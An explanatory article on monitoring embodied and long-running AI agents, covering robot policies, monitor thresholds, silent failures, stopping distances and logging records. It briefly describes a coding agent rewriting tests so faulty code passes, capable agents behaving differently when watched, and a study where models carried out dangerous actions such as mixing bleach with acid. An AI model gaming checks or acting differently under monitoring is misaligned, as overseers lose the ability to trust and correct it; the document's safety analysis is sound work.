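# Monitoring embodied and situated AI agents

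## Embodied and situated agents, and what it means to monitor them

Monitoring an AI system means watching what it does while it is in use, so that someone can notice when it goes wrong and step in. For a chatbot, this mostly means reading what it writes. But some AI systems now control robot arms and cars, and others work inside a company's software for hours or weeks. Their monitors have to follow a situation that keeps changing, partly because of what the system has done.

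A *situated agent* is an AI system that acts in an environment, physical or digital, whose later state depends on what the agent did earlier. An *embodied agent* senses and acts through a physical body, such as a robot arm, a car or a humanoid. Every embodied agent is therefore also situated, but some situated agents, such as a program that edits files on a server, have no body. *Embodied AI Agents*, an overview of research at Meta (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), also counts on-screen avatars and smart glasses as embodied. The narrower sense is more useful for monitoring because an avatar cannot directly move or damage physical objects. Fung and colleagues also hold that a robot or drone that only follows remote commands or a fixed program lacks the autonomy of an AI agent. This restriction matters a good deal for counting the machines in use.

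### The loop of observation and action

Suppose someone asks a household robot to fetch the blue cup from a cluttered table. A camera takes a picture of the table, and sensors in the arm measure the angle of each joint. These readings are the *observation*. The *state* is the actual condition of the robot and its surroundings, including what the sensors miss. For example, the cup may be full, and a wine glass may be hidden behind a cereal box. Software uses the observation and the instruction to compute a movement, such as ten centimetres forward and slightly to the left, and the arm carries it out. The movement changes the state. The gripper is now nearer to the cup, the forearm blocks part of the camera's view, and the cereal box may have shifted. The camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats until the person has the cup or the robot drops it, gets stuck or runs out of time. Each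 attempt from start to finish is a *run*, which research papers also call a rollout or an episode.

The *policy* is the function that turns observations and an instruction into actions. In a modern robot it is usually a neural network. Developers train it on recorded examples, often of people steering the same kind of arm by remote control, until its outputs resemble the recorded movements. If the arm keeps clear of glasses, that is probably because the people in the examples did, and developers don't have to write a rule for it.

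Many current robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network that has learned how images and text relate from a very large number of examples, and train it further to output robot motions. The earlier training helps the policy connect the words "blue cup" with a patch of the picture, and the later training connects that patch to movements of the arm. The policy outputs continuous motions in short batches that contain no text. For each instant, a batch has a row of numbers that specify how far the gripper should travel in each direction, how it should turn and how wide it should open. If a batch covers one second of movement, a 40-second trip to the cup takes 40 batches. In the simplest arrangement, the arm finishes each batch before the policy uses a new picture, so it moves for that second based on the old one.

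Software agents run the same loop, usually with an explicit memory and a check before each action. Xu (2026) describes one step in symbols in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of how developers build such agents. At step t, the agent collects an observation oₜ from the environment Eₜ and retrieves mₜ, the part of its memory relevant to that observation. The policy π then proposes an action by sampling from a probability distribution, aₜ ~ π(· | oₜ, mₜ). A checking component tests the proposed action. If the action passes, the agent executes it, which changes the environment to Eₜ₊₁ and updates the memory.

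A monitor has to account for randomness in the policy and for the policy's effect on its own later observations. Because the policy draws its actions from a distribution, the same table and the same request can lead to different movements on different days, so one good run guarantees little about the next. The next observation comes from Eₜ₊₁, the world as the last action left it. If the arm nudges the cereal box in the third second, every later picture shows the rearranged table, possibly in a layout that none of the policy's training examples contained.

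### Monitoring a system that only writes text

The easiest AI system to monitor is a chatbot that only answers questions. Many models write *stated reasoning*, or a chain of thought, before they answer. The prompt, reasoning and answer are all text, so a person or another language model can read them. The operator can also hold the answer back until the check is over, because an answer has no effect until someone receives it. If the answer fails the check, the user gets a refusal or a second attempt after a few seconds' delay.

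Developers have applied this approach to agents. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, note that it is now common to use a language model as the monitor. The monitor reviews the agent's tool calls (commands to other software, such as a search or a file edit) and outputs, or its stated reasoning, or both. Whether the stated reasoning can be trusted is a separate question.

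How well a monitor performs depends on the system it watches as well as on the monitor itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, uses the term *monitorability* for this, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well an observer can work out what a system is doing, and whether it is working as it should, from the system's actions, outputs and any other evidence. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, even where monitors have text to read.

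### Gaining a body, and acting over a long time

A system can differ from the text-only baseline by having a body, by acting over a long time, or both. An embodied system takes input from sensors and produces motions, so there may be no text to read, and a car in traffic cannot wait for a reviewer to finish. When an agent acts over a long time, its earlier actions affect the situations it faces later, and a monitor that checks a single action in isolation may find nothing wrong. Five examples show the range of such systems.

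| System | Body | Typical length of a run | What its actions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | None | Seconds to minutes | Little beyond the conversation |
| Coding agent | None | Minutes to days | Files, tests, sometimes live software |
| Agent running a shop | None | Weeks or months | Stock, prices, cash, dealings with customers |
| Robot arm fetching a cup | Arm and gripper | Under a minute or a few minutes | Objects within reach |
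| Self-driving car | Whole vehicle | Minutes to hours | Its place in traffic and how other road users react |

A coding agent is the most similar of these to a chatbot. To fix a bug, it reads files, changes some lines, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Nearly everything it does leaves text behind. Programmers can undo most of its edits if they keep earlier versions of their files, but they can't undo all of its actions. Xu ranks an agent's actions by how reversible they are and how much they can affect, from harmless read-only queries to deployments and payments, and describes designs in which riskier actions trigger more verification or a request for human confirmation.

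The agent running a shop also has no body, and its messages to suppliers and customers are as readable as a chatbot's. It is hard to monitor because some problems show up only over time. If it prices one product slightly below cost, a reviewer who reads that day's messages will find them polite and plausible, but comparing a month of sales with a month of invoices will reveal a loss that grows with each sale.

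The robot arm is the opposite case. Its task takes about a minute, so its history is short enough to replay, but the record consists of pictures and joint angles, and the glass may break before anyone has looked at them. A self-driving car is more extreme in the same way, because it is heavier and faster and shares its space with people who never agreed to take part. A single trip is also a long chain of decisions, each of which depends on where the last one left the car. The most extreme case would be a household robot that stays with one family, remembers where the cups go and tidies up while everyone is out, because it would combine a body with months of unattended work.

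These placements are rough. A chatbot that keeps notes on its user between conversations is already some way along the time axis, and a coding agent with permission to change a factory's software has something close to a body.

### What a monitor does

A *monitor* is a person or a program that watches an agent, scores what it observes and can raise an alarm. The steps are much the same for a chatbot and a car: record, score, compare the score with a threshold, respond, and review afterwards.

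The monitor first needs a record. For the robot, this might be timestamped camera images, joint angles, gripper forces and batches of motion commands from the policy. From the record it computes a score, for instance a number between 0 and 1 that rises as failure becomes more likely. The score might stay around 0.2 while the arm approaches the cup normally, then climb to 0.65 when the gripper closes and the force sensor registers no weight.

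The threshold determines whether the alarm sounds. It sounds at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.9, where the robot may carry an empty gripper across the room and report that the task is complete. Engineers call this a *silent failure*, a wrong or unsafe action that the system carries out while it reports normal operation. A threshold of 0.3 would catch this run and many like it, but it would also interrupt runs that were going well. The monitor's *false-alarm rate* is the share of successful runs in which it raises an alarm. With a given score, a lower threshold detects failures earlier and more often but causes more false alarms.

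An alarm does nothing by itself, so someone has to decide beforehand on a *fallback*, which is what the system does when an alarm sounds or a check blocks an action: stop, retreat, try again or call a person. Stopping is harmless when a gripper is empty, but may not be when it is holding a full cup half over the edge of a table.

In the review, people check the record to see whether the alarm was right, and may then change the threshold, retrain the policy or report an incident. At this stage, monitoring overlaps with other kinds of oversight. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) divides the oversight of AI into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. In practice, each informs the others. For example, developers can use trial runs before release to set the initial threshold, and an investigation is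 limited by the quality of the record the monitor kept.

### Mistakes and unwanted aims

AISI's primer lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and the pursuit of unsanctioned strategies as problems that monitors look for. A robot that closes its gripper on the wine glass has made a mistake, because its policy failed at the task it was given. A coding agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes has acted competently, but has done something its users did not want. If it does such things regularly, they have reason to ask what it is really aiming at.

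Mistakes and unwanted aims call for different monitors. Mistakes often leave signs unrelated to intent, such as a grip that slips, a movement unlike any in the training data, or a task that takes three times as long as usual. A monitor can learn to detect these signs from past failures. An agent that pursues an unwanted aim may act smoothly, and a capable one may also behave differently when a monitor is present, so a score based on clumsiness and surprise could easily stay low. To detect an unwanted aim, a monitor has to infer the purpose of the agent's actions.

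OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system of this second kind, which the company uses on its own internal traffic. The bottom layer consists of probes, small models that estimate a quantity such as risk from another model's *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. The layers above are a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and people handle the response.

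Most robotics work on monitoring concerns mistakes, which is a sensible priority for now. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a machine that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day goes wrong 100 times a day. Errors at that rate would be dangerous in a hospital even if the robot had no hidden aim. Mistakes and hidden aims may not remain separate problems, however. Rachman and colleagues also report that general-purpose frontier models are showing a striking ability to run robots, and a robot that takes its plans from such a model could have both problems.

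### How many such machines are in use

Chatbots are far more widely used than any AI system with a body. Google's Gemini app alone had reached 1 billion users by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Software agents are harder to count, because one customer can start hundreds of them and shut them down within the hour.

Most robots in use are single-purpose machines that paint cars or assemble circuit boards over and over, as Rachman and colleagues point out. A robot that repeats a fixed program is not an AI agent by the test that Fung and colleagues apply. The largest figure for robots is therefore also the most misleading as a count of embodied agents. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and installed more than 600,000 during the year, according to *Five Million Robots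 now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body.

The numbers are smaller outside factories, and the machines are more varied. Sellers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics, according to the federation's figures in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The same release puts sales of full-size humanoids at about 7,000 and adds that most current uses are specialised and often need a person to steer the robot remotely. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 humanoids shipped in 2026. Comparing the two figures probably overstates a year's growth, because the federation counts only humanoids taller than 140 centimetres and excludes those meant for research or entertainment.

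Robotaxis are the clearest case of embodied agents in daily public use. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had opened its service to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The company does not publish the exact size of its fleet. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), a German-language blog post, relays city-by-city estimates from Bloomberg that add up to roughly 3,600 cars, though this figure warrants some caution.

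The number of rides is more reliable, at least in California, where the state regulator collects it. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. Waymo's remote staff still helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, about four times for every hundred rides.

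## Why acting in the world makes monitoring harder

A robotaxi that has stopped in the road is easy to flag, because anyone can see that something is wrong. It is harder to detect a machine that keeps operating while mistaken about its surroundings. A coding agent can make the same kind of mistake, but its monitor has much better information for detecting it.

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that coding agents are easier to monitor than embodied ones because they can use tools that programmers built long before there were agents. A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, shows it the results and limits what it may do. A coding agent's harness can rely on text files, on programs that return a code for success or failure, and on a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where mistakes do little damage. A robot in a kitchen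 has no ready-made equivalents, so Wang and colleagues had to build substitutes into Thea, their own robot harness. The substitutes' shortcomings are a good guide to what makes monitoring hard.

### What the sensors miss

A warehouse robot has to drive down an aisle to reach a pallet. Its map shows a clear aisle, but the map is out of date, and a stack of goods blocks the camera's view of a spot where someone may be standing. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses a case like this to show how a bad decision can pass several checks. A filter for harmful instructions lets the request through because fetching a pallet isn't malicious. The motor controller accepts the speed because it is safe according to the map. The paper's author, Or, runs a company, STATE16, and argues for an independent layer of checks between the model and the motors. His definitions are useful whether or not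 one accepts that argument.

Engineers call the underlying problem *partial observability*. The sensors capture only part of the state, so two different states can produce the same observation. From where the robot is, the aisle looks the same with or without a person behind the goods. Even a cleverer monitor can't tell the two apart from the same picture. It needs another viewpoint or a memory of what the robot saw earlier. Thea's memory is a list of objects, each with a rough position, a confidence value and the time the robot last saw it. A monitor can use the list to find where the cup was ten minutes ago, but someone may have moved it since.

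Brief events can also fall between two camera frames. *HomeSafe-Bench (2026)*, a test of how well vision-language models spot unsafe actions in video of household robots, found that detection was best at about five frames per second. Lower rates missed brief hazards, and much higher rates added noise. At five frames per second, a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels 24 centimetres between frames.

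### Silent failure, and why a likely action may be unsafe

Or turns the idea of a silent failure into a formula. At time t the policy proposes an action, and a check returns a decision ρₜ: authorise the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or refer the matter to a person. Let Mₜ be 1 if the action would pass the check given the *true* state, and 0 if it would not. Let Vₜ be 1 if the evidence available at that moment is good enough to act on, and 0 otherwise. Then

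Fₜ = 1 if ρₜ = authorise and (Mₜ = 0 or Vₜ = 0); otherwise Fₜ = 0.

A silent failure occurs when Fₜ is 1. If the robot enters the aisle while someone is standing there, Mₜ is 0 and the decision is clearly a failure. The definition also covers a robot that enters on an old map and finds the aisle empty. Nobody gets hurt, but the decision still counts as a failure because Vₜ is 0. This is stricter than ordinary usage, but it is justified because a robot that keeps driving on evidence this poor will eventually enter an aisle where someone is standing.

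The formula also explains why silent failures are hard to count. Mₜ depends on the true state, which the monitor does not have during the run, so it can only estimate whether the evidence is good enough. A simulator can supply the true state, and an investigation afterwards sometimes can too.

The policy's own confidence is not reliable evidence that an action is safe. If a policy draws its actions from a probability distribution, that distribution depends only on the observations and the goal, while safety depends on the actual state of the world. Suppose that a person is behind the goods in one out of every 200 scenes that look the same to the robot, and that the policy gives "drive forward" a probability of 0.97 in all 200. The 0.97 reflects how strongly training favours driving forward after such observations. It does not measure the risk of hitting someone, which is 1 in 200 and far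 too high for a robot that passes the spot 100 times a day.

Many VLAs output each movement as a series of tokens, the units in which language models produce text, each with a probability. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models (2025)* points out that training makes these probabilities reflect confidence in the next action, and that they only indirectly indicate how the run will end. *VLAConf (2026)* instead estimates the chance of success from the policy's internal features, which also works for policies that output continuous motions. Even a perfect estimate of success wouldn't show whether the robot did damage along the way, such as breaking a wine glass while delivering a blue cup.

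### Little time to check, and often no undo

A chatbot's operator can hold an answer back for as long as the check takes. A moving machine covers ground in the meantime. Or gives the standard formula for the distance a robot needs in order to stop:

d = vτ + v²/2a + m,

where v is the speed, τ the delay between sensing and braking, a the braking deceleration and m a safety margin. For a speed of 1.2 m/s, a delay of 0.25 s, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot rolls 0.30 m before the brakes act and another 0.45 m while braking. With the margin, it needs 0.95 m. If the stack of goods leaves only 0.8 m that the robot can be sure is clear, it should not go ahead at this speed, however confident the policy is.

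Adding a monitor that takes 2 seconds to check the picture and return a result, while the robot keeps rolling, increases the delay to 2.25 s, the distance covered before braking to 2.70 m, and the total distance to 3.35 m. In the aisle, the robot would cover the available 0.8 m in two-thirds of a second, long before the monitor returned a result.

The robot could instead wait for each answer. If the 40-second trip to fetch the cup consists of one-second batches of motion, a 2-second check before each batch lengthens the trip to two minutes. Waiting also doesn't solve the problem in a room with people, because the picture is two seconds old by the time the answer arrives, and people may have moved. Much faster monitors exist. The risk checker trained for robot arms in *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes 32 milliseconds, during which the warehouse robot would roll about 4 centimetres.

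Speed matters so much because many physical actions are irreversible. A coding agent can test a change on a copy of the program and then discard the copy. A robot can rehearse in a simulator, but as Wang and colleagues note, that meets only part of the need, and once the robot is at work no sandbox contains its actions. They conclude that safety checks have to come before the action. Software agents also take irreversible steps, such as payments, but these are often few and easy to identify, whereas a robot carrying a full glass could spill it at almost any moment.

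After a monitor blocks a bad action, the robot still has to do something, for example if its arm is over a hob. When Shan and colleagues' checker rejects a batch of motion in simulation, the arm backs towards an earlier position in at most 16 small steps, and it stops altogether after three rejections in a row. Choosing the right response can be harder than recognising the danger. *EmbodiSafety (2026)* tested sixteen models on 1,632 tasks in homes, workplaces, industrial sites and public places, and found a gap between judging a risk correctly and choosing a feasible way to handle it.

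### Motions that nobody can read

When a coding agent is about to delete a folder, the command contains the word "delete" or something similar. But a robot's next second of movement is specified by a table of numbers, and the same table can be harmless in one room and cause a collision in another. A reader would have to work out where the numbers put the arm and compare that with the positions of everything nearby.

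Shan and colleagues tested whether ten general-purpose AI models could predict if a robot's commands would cause a hazard, such as a collision or a dropped object, mostly within about a second. They wrote 300 questions, each with camera views, the robot's current position and a proposed batch of commands. The models also received the meaning, units and timing of every number. In 101 pairs of questions, the situation was the same and only the commands differed, so a model could not get both right by judging the scene alone.

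The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached a balanced accuracy of 73%, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 63%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of hazards caught and the share of safe motions accepted, so guessing scores 50%. The models did well when the hazard was explicit in the commands, but they missed most collisions that arose from joint positions for two arms. When a knife was near a hand, they tended to react to the knife rather than the hand's position. Richer inputs and an example of each type of hazard raised the best score to 81%.

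The small checker that Shan and colleagues trained for the purpose scored 94%, so the danger can be detected from the inputs. However, it had the advantage of training on about 25,000 labelled examples from the same procedure that generates hazards. On four robot tasks that were not in its training data, its balanced accuracy fell to 76%. Monitors can learn to interpret motion commands, but so far they seem to learn much of this separately for each task.

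### No signal that a task is done

A program returns a code when it exits, but a vision-language-action model keeps producing movements, and when the gripper closes, no signal shows whether it is holding the cup, the rim of the cup or air. Wang and colleagues filled this gap with an evaluator, a vision-language model that compares the camera images after each manipulation with a short description of what success should look like. The evaluator is not given the reasoning of the model in charge, so a confident but mistaken account of the action cannot affect its assessment.

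The evaluator classified 90 moments from runs on three robots, divided equally between completed, unfinished and failed actions, and was right 93.3% of the time. All six errors were false successes, two on failed actions and four on unfinished ones. The sample is small, but the pattern is concerning because monitors are meant to prevent this kind of error.

A simple model shows how much depends on the evaluator. Suppose that each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, that the evaluator judges correctly with probability α, and that the robot may try up to k times. The robot tries again whenever the evaluator reports a failure, rightly or wrongly, which happens with probability r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α. The chance that the step ends in a real success, recognised as such, is then

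p* = pα(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r).

With p = 0.8, α = 0.93 and five tries, r is 0.242 and p* is about 0.98. A task of five such steps succeeds 91% of the time, compared with 33% if the robot attempts each step once without checking. Retrying with an evaluator that guesses (α = 0.5) never improves on a single attempt.

Running out of tries accounts for fewer than one step in a thousand, so nearly all of the remaining 9% are failed attempts that the evaluator passed. The harness fixes most failures, but almost all of those left go undetected. In Thea, the error can also spread. If the evaluator wrongly confirms a pickup, the list of objects changes to show the cup in the gripper instead of on the table. Later decisions then build on that false entry, as does any monitor that relies on the list.

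### When agent and monitor share a sensor

Thea's evaluator is independent of the agent's reasoning, but the evaluator and the agent both depend on the robot's cameras. A monitor is most useful when it makes different errors from the agent. Suppose an agent and its monitor each miss 1 obstacle in 100. If their misses are independent, both overlook the same obstacle once in 10,000 times. If half of each one's misses come from glare in a shared camera, both overlook it at least once in 200 times, or fifty times as often.

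Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone and requires a human driver to supervise it. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been examining crashes in sun glare, dust and similar conditions. The inquiry covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to *NHTSA's FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions (2026)*. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update to the detector might have made a difference in three of the nine.

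The investigation is still open and may find other causes. In July 2026, *NHTSA's Information Request ID EA26002-01 (2026)* asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction and then to warn the driver. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us". Radar would not detect everything, but glare that blinds a camera does not affect it, so a disagreement between the two could have served as a warning.

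Sharing parts between a policy and its checker also has advantages. The checker built by Shan and colleagues predicts what a motion will do with the same video model that the policy uses. It reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7% on their validation data, compared with 87.6% for a separately trained model of the same design. These averages don't show how often the policy and its checker are wrong at the same time, which is what matters for silent failures.

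### Whether difficulty grows with embodiment

All this suggests that monitoring should get steadily harder from a chatbot to a simulated robot to a physical one, but nobody appears to have tested the same monitor on the same task in all three settings. The closest study, *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), tested the agents rather than monitors. It gave six frontier models eleven tasks in which a seemingly harmless request involves a hidden danger. In one, a laboratory robot has to make up a solution from two bottles that turn out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid, which together release chlorine gas. In another, a robot has to put a knife down, and the only free space is a child's toy box.

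Each task came in six versions. In the first, the model answered a chat question about an imagined robot. The next four, in order, addressed the model as the robot, replaced the written description with a picture, asked for a plan in robot commands, and let the model act one command at a time using text reports. In the last, it controlled a simulated arm using camera images. The information that revealed the danger was available in every version. The model acted unsafely in 14% of runs in chat and 47% in the simulator, including runs where it did so after an operator pressed it to go ahead.

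The increase in the average came from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, showed no measurable rise. A simulated body does not by itself make a model unsafe, and Alt suggests the difference may lie in how broadly developers train their models for safety.

In unsafe runs, the model did not mention the danger 3% of the time when it gave a single answer and 32% of the time when it acted step by step. A monitor that reads the model's text would therefore see fewer warnings in step-by-step runs, although part of the gap arises because Alt counted only what the model had written before the unsafe command. The model still flagged the danger before acting in 55% of the unsafe step-by-step runs. For example, DeepSeek's model noted that the mixture would produce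 chlorine, decided to mention this in its final report, and poured. A monitor that read the note in time could have stopped the pour.

The simulator also made the runs with the arm easier to score, because Alt's program could read the true state directly and check, for instance, whether the bleach had reached the acid. The chat answers needed another AI model as judge, and some were ambiguous because the model being tested had invented a safe place that was not in the scene, such as a knife block. In a physical laboratory, a program can't read the true state directly, so monitoring that works in simulation may not work there.

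### The case for bodies being easier to watch

One can reasonably argue that a body makes an AI system easier to control. A robot arm on a fixed base cannot hurt anyone beyond its reach, and it cannot copy itself. Its effects are also visible. If a cup falls, two people watching the video will probably agree that it fell, but they may disagree about why a software agent changed a file.

Physical limits can also make up for a slow monitor. If the hardware caps the warehouse robot's speed at 0.25 m/s, its stopping distance with the 2-second monitor falls from 3.35 m to 0.78 m, just within the 0.8 m of clear floor. The cap works even if the policy is badly wrong and the monitor has no information about the robot's goal. However, the robot now takes 40 seconds to travel ten metres of aisle instead of about 8. A limit on gripping force works similarly, and independent sensors can enforce other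 limits. Thea uses a laser scanner to measure the distance to the nearest obstacles and shortens or blocks the robot's movements accordingly, regardless of the controlling model's commands.

Shan and colleagues tested checks of this kind on a real arm, in staged situations that led to a hazard in 43 of 60 runs. A collision check that used only depth measurements cut this to 19, and their learned checker cut it to 6. In simulation, a purely geometric check with exact knowledge of where everything was reduced unwanted contacts from 52 to 11 in 400 runs. It reduced cases of dropped or toppled objects only from 56 to 49, since geometry is little help in predicting whether, for example, a wet glass will slip. The learned checker reduced these cases to 25.

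Bystanders are a weaker safeguard than they seem. The drivers in the Tesla crashes could see the road without relying on the car's cameras and were responsible for taking over, but NHTSA thinks they may not have known that the system could no longer see properly or that they needed to step in. A person can check a machine only while paying attention, and people have little reason to keep paying attention to a machine that usually works.

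The argument from physical limits is strongest for small, slow machines in places where few people go, and it weakens as speed and weight increase. A car at 15 m/s covers 30 metres in the two seconds that the slow monitor needs, and nobody can limit its speed to walking pace on a main road.

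## Recording what the agent sensed and did

When a monitor is too slow to stop a robot, people can still find out afterwards what went wrong if the robot kept a usable record.

### What a usable record contains

Suppose the warehouse robot drives into the aisle and hits someone who was standing behind the stack of goods. An investigator will need timestamped sensor streams to check whether any part of the person was visible to the camera, and the *state estimate* (the software's working picture of the robot and its surroundings) to check where the software placed the obstacles. The investigator will also need records of both the action the policy proposed and the action the robot executed, which can differ because a safety filter may shorten a movement or a wheel may slip.

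The record should also include the versions of the model and its surrounding software, since the developer may have replaced the policy by the time anyone investigates. It should include alarms and human interventions too. If a remote operator steered the robot around an obstacle and the log doesn't show this, the policy will seem better than it is.

*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) also recommends recording the controller's internal variables, and keeping sensor recordings lossless where possible. One reason is that supervising a live robot is stressful and takes a lot of attention. With recordings, engineers can study the details later, using a time slider and a 3D reconstruction of the robot's posture.

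### One decision in nine fields

Or, who defined silent failure in terms of a check on each action, also proposes a minimal record of that check. In symbols, the record at time t is

ξₜ = (o≤ₜ, aₜ, sₜ, Cₜ, eₜ, ρₜ, fₜ),

where o≤ₜ stands for the observations so far, aₜ for the proposed action, sₜ for the state estimate, Cₜ for the constraints in force, eₜ for the evidence available to the check, ρₜ for the decision and fₜ for the fallback. Or also lists the record's contents in words, adding timing and an audit trace, which makes nine fields. The table fills them in with invented entries for the warehouse robot and for a coding agent that is about to delete a folder.

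| Field | Robot about to enter an aisle | Coding agent about to delete a folder |
|---|---|---|
| Observation context | Camera frames and laser scans so far, with times | Messages, files and command outputs so far |
| Proposed action | Drive forward at 1.2 m/s | The delete command and the folder's path |
| State estimate | Robot's position; aisle clear according to the map | Often none beyond the agent's own notes |
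| State-validity evidence | Map 40 minutes old; one corner hidden | Whether the agent has just listed the folder's contents |
| Active constraints | Speed limit, closed zones, minimum clearance | Folders that the agent may change |
| Decision | Modify | Refer to a person |
| Fallback or modification | Drive at 0.25 m/s | Wait for approval |
| Timing | Times of proposal and decision; last moment to stop | Times of request, approval and execution |
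| Audit trace | Versions of model, map and rules; reason code | Model version, permission settings, reason |

Records of whether the agent's information was valid when it acted let an investigator distinguish a bad action from a reasonable action based on bad information. They also expose near misses. If a robot relies on an old map to enter an aisle that happens to be empty, the map's age may be the only sign that anything was wrong.

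The timing field shows whether a correct decision came soon enough to matter. Suppose a check intervenes on 90 of 100 invalid actions, but in 30 of those cases the robot can no longer stop. The intervention rate would be 90%, but the "pre-commit" rate, which counts only interventions made while the robot could still stop, would be 60%. A log without times can give only the intervention rate.

Or's review includes no trial of the record on a robot. The record also has no field for what the motors actually did, which is a significant gap. If the check reduces the speed to 0.25 m/s but a faulty controller drives at 1.2 m/s, all nine entries can still look fine.

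A software agent's trace, the sequence of its messages, tool calls and results, supplies much of this record without extra work. It can contain the exact text the model received, so an engineer can rerun the same model version on it, although randomness may change the answer. Traces rarely show what other programs changed between the agent's steps, and after several weeks they may be too long for anyone to read. According to *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a blocked message in a software system has no lasting effect, whereas overseeing a robot involves continuous measurements such as joint positions, contact forces and distances to people.

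### Clocks and log files

A robot's sensors often have separate clocks. If the camera's clock is 100 milliseconds behind the laser scanner's, their combined data will be misaligned by 12 centimetres for a robot moving at 1.2 m/s, and by 1.5 metres for a car at 15 m/s. The log can also show events in the wrong order, such as a car braking before the pedestrian appears. Engineers therefore synchronise the clocks over the robot's internal network. The Network Time Protocol usually keeps them within milliseconds of each other, and the Precision Time Protocol, with suitable hardware, within about a microsecond. A good log also stores when the sensor took each measurement and when the message arrived, because the policy cannot react to data it has not yet received.

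Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework in which each software component publishes messages on named channels. A recorder saves these messages, with timestamps, to a file called a *bag*. Engineers can play the bag back later to test, for example, whether a new obstacle detector would have found a person the old one missed. They can test a new driving policy this way only until it chooses a different action from the one recorded. If it turns left where the robot drove straight on, the later camera images no longer show what the robot would have seen.

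Recent versions of ROS save bags by default in MCAP, an open format for mixed data such as images, laser scans and text. An MCAP file can include a description of how each type of message is laid out, so other programs can read the data years later without the robot's original software. It can also include an index for jumping to a particular minute. Since the recorder only adds to the end of the file, most of the data survives if the power fails during recording.

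### Storage and ring buffers

A robot with four cameras, each producing 5 megabits per second, records 2.5 megabytes per second, or 9 gigabytes an hour. An hour of a coding agent's text takes up perhaps a few megabytes. Fifty such robots working 16 hours a day would produce 7.2 terabytes daily. Nearly all of this is video. Sending an arm seven four-byte numbers 50 times a second adds only about 5 megabytes an hour.

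The video is also heavily compressed at that rate. Uncompressed colour video at 1920 by 1080 pixels and 30 frames per second takes about 1,500 megabits per second, 300 times as much. Compression discards fine detail, possibly including the faint edge of a wine glass. If the policy worked from the original images, it may choose a different action when an engineer reruns it on the stored ones.

A common way to save space is a *ring buffer*, a fixed amount of storage in which new data overwrites the oldest. When an event such as hard braking, an unexpected force or a press of the stop button occurs, the system copies the minutes around it to permanent storage. Five minutes of video from the four cameras take only 750 megabytes.

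Ring buffers work much better for crashes than for silent failures, which may not trigger a save. If a household robot puts a knife in a toy box at noon and a parent finds it at six, a five-minute buffer will have overwritten the recording. A sensible compromise is to keep the small streams (commands, joint angles, decisions and versions) for a long time, save video around triggers, and add some randomly chosen minutes of ordinary operation. The random samples may catch failures that no trigger covers, and they show developers what normal runs look like.

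### From flight recorders to robots

Flight data recorders came into use on larger aircraft in 1958, and modern ones record more than 1,000 quantities, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). Their most widespread descendants are the event data recorders in cars. Both overwrite their oldest data, but a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, while a car's recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds, as *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes. Half a minute of speed and braking data helps to reconstruct a collision, but it may be little help in working out why a driving program was in that lane.

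Records of automated driving also need to show whether the person or the software was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems and took effect in 2021, requires a *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD) for this purpose. The DSSAD records when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre. These times can help to establish who was in control at a given second. The DSSAD does not need camera images, so its records cannot show why the software overlooked a pedestrian.

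For robots, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" in 2017. They called it ethical because they thought it would be irresponsible to put social robots, which interact directly with people, into use without one. The 2022 draft standard describes a recorder that receives data from the robot but never sends any back, so it cannot affect the robot's behaviour. It has fields for each motor's commanded position and the position the motor reached, which would fill the gap in Or's record. Other fields hold camera images, sound, the robot's decisions with reasons, and the time on the robot's own clock in case it differs from the recorder's.

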